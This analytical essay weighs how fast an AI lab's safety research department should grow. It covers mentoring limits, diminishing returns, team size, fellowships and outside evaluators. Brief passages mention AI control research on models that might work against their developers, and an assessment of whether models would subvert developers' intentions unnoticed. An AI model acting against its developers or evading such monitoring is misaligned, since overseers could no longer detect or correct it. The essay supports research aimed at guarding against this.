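A large company can contain a productive small team. Olson writes in Mint that a core team of roughly a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's work on protein folding. That work is the company's best-known scientific success and led to a Nobel Prize. One success can't show that small teams work best.

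The evidence on large fields is a better argument for caution. In fields that publish more papers, attention concentrates on established work and a smaller share of new papers is highly disruptive. Something similar could happen inside a department if everyone reads the same internal documents and wants the same few leaders' approval. But this evidence comes from fields with thousands of papers a year, and adding ninety people at one company would barely change the field's size.

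The independence of a department's projects may therefore matter more than its headcount. Farquhar and Shah want all their team's work to feed into one approach, although that approach includes many different bets. A shared plan helps people avoid repeating each other's work, but thirty small projects based on the same assumption could all fail together. A lab could reduce this risk by reserving some projects for people who reject the main plan.

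### How fast can mentors train newcomers?

If newcomers have a lot to learn, the supply of experienced people limits how fast a department can grow. Suppose ten people in a department of 30 can mentor, and each can train two newcomers a year. The department can hire up to 20 people in the first year. How many it can hire later depends on how soon the newcomers can become mentors. The table assumes that recruits join at the start of each year and that nobody leaves.

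| When newcomers can mentor | Headcount in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 50 | 110 | 290 | 830 |
| After two years | 50 | 70 | 130 | 230 |
| Never | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 |

The department could reach 120 people in the third year if newcomers can mentor after one or two years, but not until the fifth year if they never mentor. The largest numbers in the table are unrealistic because computing power, managers or suitable candidates would run out first. Departures would also slow growth. If 10% of a 120-person department left each year, six mentors would be fully occupied training their replacements.

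Mentoring also takes time from research. If each newcomer needs one day a week of a mentor's time, two newcomers take 40% of it, and the ten mentors lose four person-years of work in the first year. If the 20 newcomers are half as productive as an average colleague during that year, they add ten person-years. The department gains research overall unless an hour of a mentor's time is worth more than two and a half times an hour of an average colleague's. That is possible, since the best mentors may also be the people with the best ideas.

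Two trainees a year is an assumption, but Anthropic's fellowship shows that a lab can train many people. The company pays fellows to spend four months on a safety project, mentored by one of its researchers. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and that over 65% have published work from the fellowship. It also says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full time. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the mentors spent, the figure a lab planning an expansion would most want.

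Anthropic said in an earlier advert that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The lower figure now is weak evidence that quality fell or mentors became overstretched as the programme grew, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and the earlier figure counted papers produced, not necessarily published.

Based on the adverts, each fellow costs roughly $125,000 before counting the mentor's time. This covers a stipend of $3,850 a week for 17 weeks and $15,000 a month for computing. If 35% join the company, the cost is about $360,000 per hire. Recruitment is only part of what this money pays for, because the fellows also do research and some go on to safety jobs elsewhere. The company also sees how fellows work for four months before deciding whether to hire them.

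So the growing burden of knowledge is a reason to plan how fast to hire, but not a reason to stop hiring. A lab could grow faster by hiring people who can already mentor. But the wider field might gain little if those people came from other safety teams and their former colleagues lost a mentor.

### If progress gets harder, is hiring futile?

When each researcher achieves less than before, a lab has to hire more of them to keep progressing at the same rate, as the chip industry did. Keeping the safety team at its present size would make sense only if maintaining that rate were no longer worth the cost of the extra staff.

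Falling productivity in one topic can also be a reason to move people instead of hiring more. Farquhar and Shah believe they have already made much of the easy progress in monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They plan to put more effort into models whose reasoning people can't read. The next person may add far more to a topic that hardly anyone has studied than to chain-of-thought monitoring.

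Hiring can be futile when the work has a deadline and partial progress has no value. Suppose a lab needs a safeguard before it releases a model in a year, and building it takes 40 person-years. A team of ten will miss the deadline, and so will a team of 20. The lab would have to hire many more people, postpone the release or choose a simpler safeguard. Most safety research isn't all or nothing like this, but some safeguards may be.

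### When do diminishing returns justify a halt?

Diminishing returns don't justify a halt if the next person's contribution is still worth the cost. Since that contribution is λ (the duplication exponent) times the average researcher's output, hiring is worthwhile if:

average value per researcher > cost per researcher / λ

Suppose a researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power. For another hire to be worthwhile, the average researcher's output must be worth at least $1.33 million if λ is 0.75, $2 million if it is 0.5 and $5 million if it is 0.2. Putting a dollar value on safety research is very difficult, but a lab implicitly does so when it decides how many people to hire. An extra project that could noticeably reduce the chance of a catastrophe might be justified even if λ is 0.2, but one that repeats work another team has nearly finished wouldn't be, even if λ is 1.

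The lab also has to compare hiring with its alternatives. If λ is 0.5, an outside researcher who costs the same as a new employee would add more than that employee, even if the outside researcher achieves only 60% as much as the average employee. This assumes that the outside researcher doesn't duplicate work that the lab or anyone else is doing.

Another alternative is to delay a release. Doubling the time doubles total output, whereas doubling the number of people multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5. A delay also gives newcomers time to learn. But the lab loses revenue, and a less careful competitor may release a similar model in the meantime. OpenAI says in its November 2026 post that it pauses internal training and holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

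### Expanding from 30 people to 120

Suppose a lab wants to expand a research department from 30 people to 120, about the size Glass.ai estimated for Anthropic's safety staff. The department currently runs an average of 7.5 four-person projects. After expanding, it could run 15 projects of eight people or 30 projects of four.

A single λ for the whole department can't distinguish these plans, because both have 120 people. A slightly more detailed formula can:

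output = (number of projects)^b × (people per project)^a

Here b is below 1 if projects duplicate each other's work, and a is below 1 if people get in each other's way within a project. The table shows each plan's output relative to the original department's. Rows where a and b are equal correspond to a single λ with that value.

| b | a | 15 projects of eight | 30 projects of four |
|---|---|---|---|
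| 1 | 1 | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.8 times | 4.0 times |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

These figures assume that computing power also grows fourfold, that new staff, once trained, are as able as existing staff, and that problems don't become harder during the expansion. They also leave out the time mentors lose to training. Total output rises in every row, but at a λ of 0.2 the lab would pay four times as much for a third more output.

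Adding teams works better than enlarging projects if b is higher than a. That seems somewhat more likely for research, because managers can prevent much of the duplication between projects. The exponent of 0.57 for British biology groups is also weak evidence that a is fairly low, since those groups weren't single projects. But some projects need eight people with different skills, and a team of four would never finish them.

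The measured effect of team size on disruption hardly changes the comparison. Among papers by the same author, those with four more authors score on average about 0.0007 lower on the disruption index (D), or 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve and 5% of four-person projects were highly disruptive, about 4.5% of eight-person projects would be.

Suppose each project produces one paper, however many people work on it. Thirty projects of four people would produce 1.5 highly disruptive papers on average, and 15 projects of eight would produce 0.7. Almost all of the difference comes from running twice as many projects. If projects of eight finished twice as fast, both plans would produce 30 papers, with an average of 1.5 highly disruptive papers from the teams of four and 1.35 from the teams of eight.

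This calculation depends on the relationship being causal, which none of the studies shows. It also depends on results from journals applying to AI safety, and on D measuring something the lab wants. Real D scores don't follow a bell curve, so the effect on the most disruptive papers could be larger. Even so, the average effect is so small that a lab would do better to choose each project's size to suit the work, and to consider how many people help lead the project.

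The shortage of experienced people also limits which plans are possible in the first few years. Thirty projects need about thirty leads. If the ten people who can mentor are also the only ones who can lead projects, and newcomers need two years before they can lead one, the department would average five people per project in the first year and seven in the second. In the third year, the first 20 recruits could become leads, and 120 people could work in thirty teams of four. A lab that wants many small teams may therefore have to start with larger ones. Managers could plan for this by choosing early projects that are easy to split later.

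Labs also add specialised teams. In 2025, for instance, Google DeepMind created a subteam to apply research on models' internal workings to the safety of models in use. A team like this lets a lab start a different kind of work without reorganising its existing projects.

### The case for expanding quickly

The best argument for rapid expansion is that training takes time, so a lab that waits until it urgently needs more people will be too late. In the example where newcomers take two years to become mentors, the department can reach 130 people in the third year. If it starts hiring a year later, it can reach only 70 by then. The department loses more than one year's recruits because those recruits would have helped to train others.

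Farquhar and Shah argue that more people would let their team do more of the kind of work they are proud of, much of which they think nobody else would have done. They have an obvious interest in attracting applicants, but they also argue that outside researchers can't simply replace their staff, who have access to the most capable models, information about how the company built them, and a lot of computing power.

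Olson thinks a few hundred people are too few to oversee systems that their own creators warn could do great harm. The safety team's small share of staff doesn't prove this, because a company may need many more people to sell and maintain a product than to check it. Robinson's argument about redundancy is more specific. If a lab releases models faster than its staff can test them carefully, it needs more testers or fewer releases, whatever share of its staff works on safety.

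AI systems that can do research might weaken the case for hiring, since they could do much of the new hires' work before those hires finish training. Shah expects AI to accelerate safety research about as much as other AI research, if companies devote the computing power to it. But people would still have to decide which results to trust, and someone hired today might become a competent reviewer by the time the lab needs many more reviewers.

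### The case for slower growth and outside groups

Shah's account of his work is a good argument for slower growth, though none of these leaders calls for it. If a company can make only a few safety changes to a model at once, doubling the safety team won't double the number of changes. The company might gain more by making models easier to change, or by persuading the teams that build them to give safety a higher priority.

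Rapid hiring might also weaken the agreement that lets a team work quickly. Farquhar and Shah say their team gets a lot done because its members share an understanding of the risks, although they disagree about details. A larger team would have to explain its aims to more people and might find fewer candidates who share them. But an exploratory research department could need newcomers who question shared assumptions.

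Funding outside groups has two advantages, new ideas and independence. Shah, who works at Google DeepMind, considers Redwood Research's work on AI control probably the most useful outside research for the company. AI control means keeping a model's actions safe even if the model might be working against its developers. Redwood proposed ways to compare safeguards, and distinguished models that developers can trust to monitor others from those they can't. Google DeepMind had already intended to monitor its models, but Redwood's work strongly influenced how Shah thinks about monitoring.

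Shah and Farquhar's team has also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Shah and Farquhar write that some of their ideas gain little from access to a frontier lab, so it can be better for outsiders to pursue them. A lab could keep projects that need confidential models or information in-house and fund outsiders to do the rest. Advising outsiders still takes experienced people's time, but probably less than managing them as employees.

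Independence matters most when the question is whether the lab itself is being careful enough. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* for more journalists, advocates and experts to hold AI companies to account, and for more employees willing to object. Paying critics directly would compromise them, so a lab that wants this scrutiny would have to give up control over the money and what the critics publish.

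A small outside team can do a useful amount of checking if it has enough access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models and safeguards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo is contributing six people for four months, or two person-years. They will examine, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice if the models did.

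The blogger welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The assessors have a separate employer, but these conditions limit their independence.

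Contact between employees and outsiders can also lead to conflict. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute the accusation and fear that the company will use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict independent oversight. Whoever is right, a lab that relies on outside groups needs clear rules about what its staff may tell them.

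Outside groups can't use unlimited money quickly either, because they need mentors too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 500 full-time staff at 49 organisations working on AI policy, governance and advocacy, an average of about ten each. It estimates that staff numbers grow by about 30% a year. At that rate, quadrupling would take more than five years, compared with three years in the two-year mentoring example. Technical groups may grow at a different rate, but they also need the experienced people the labs are trying to hire.

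### How could a lab measure its own returns?

A lab could learn more from its own records than from another study of journal papers. For each project, it could record the hours each person worked, the computing power used, the time spent waiting for it, and the hours experienced staff spent teaching. Researchers could also note when they discover that another team has already done the same experiment. Recording help from AI agents separately would keep the lab from mistaking the effect of better tools for the effect of hiring.

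The lab would also need a measure of success suited to each kind of work. Experts who don't know how many people worked on a project could rate exploratory research, including useful negative results, a year later. Engineers could record whether a safeguard reached users and whether it damaged anything else. Neither measure requires publication, so secret work would count too.

A simple before-and-after comparison would reveal little about λ. Suppose headcount rises from 30 to 60 and the number of useful results rises from 20 to 30 a year. The estimate is:

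λ = ln(30/20) / ln(60/30) ≈ 0.58

But with so few results, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.4, which is consistent with anything from no benefit to more than proportional growth. Harder problems or half-trained newcomers could also affect the estimate. Several labs would get a more precise estimate by pooling their data, if they could agree on what counts as a useful result.

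Random assignment would deal with some of these problems. If twelve new recruits would fit equally well into existing projects or new teams, the lab could assign them by lot. It could also randomise which of several suitable projects gets an extra person first. But the number of projects needed in each group is roughly 16 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.5 would take about 64 projects per group, and an effect of 0.05 would take 6,400. No lab could confirm the measured effect of team size on disruption this way, but it might detect a large problem with how it organises projects.

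Testing is easier to measure because a lab can plant known faults in a model and see how many its staff find. It can also estimate how many real faults remain, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Two teams test the same model without talking to each other. If one finds 12 serious faults, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. The teams have found 14 between them, so about one remains. The true total will be higher than the estimate if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of fault. A lab could check for this by asking an outside group to test the model too.
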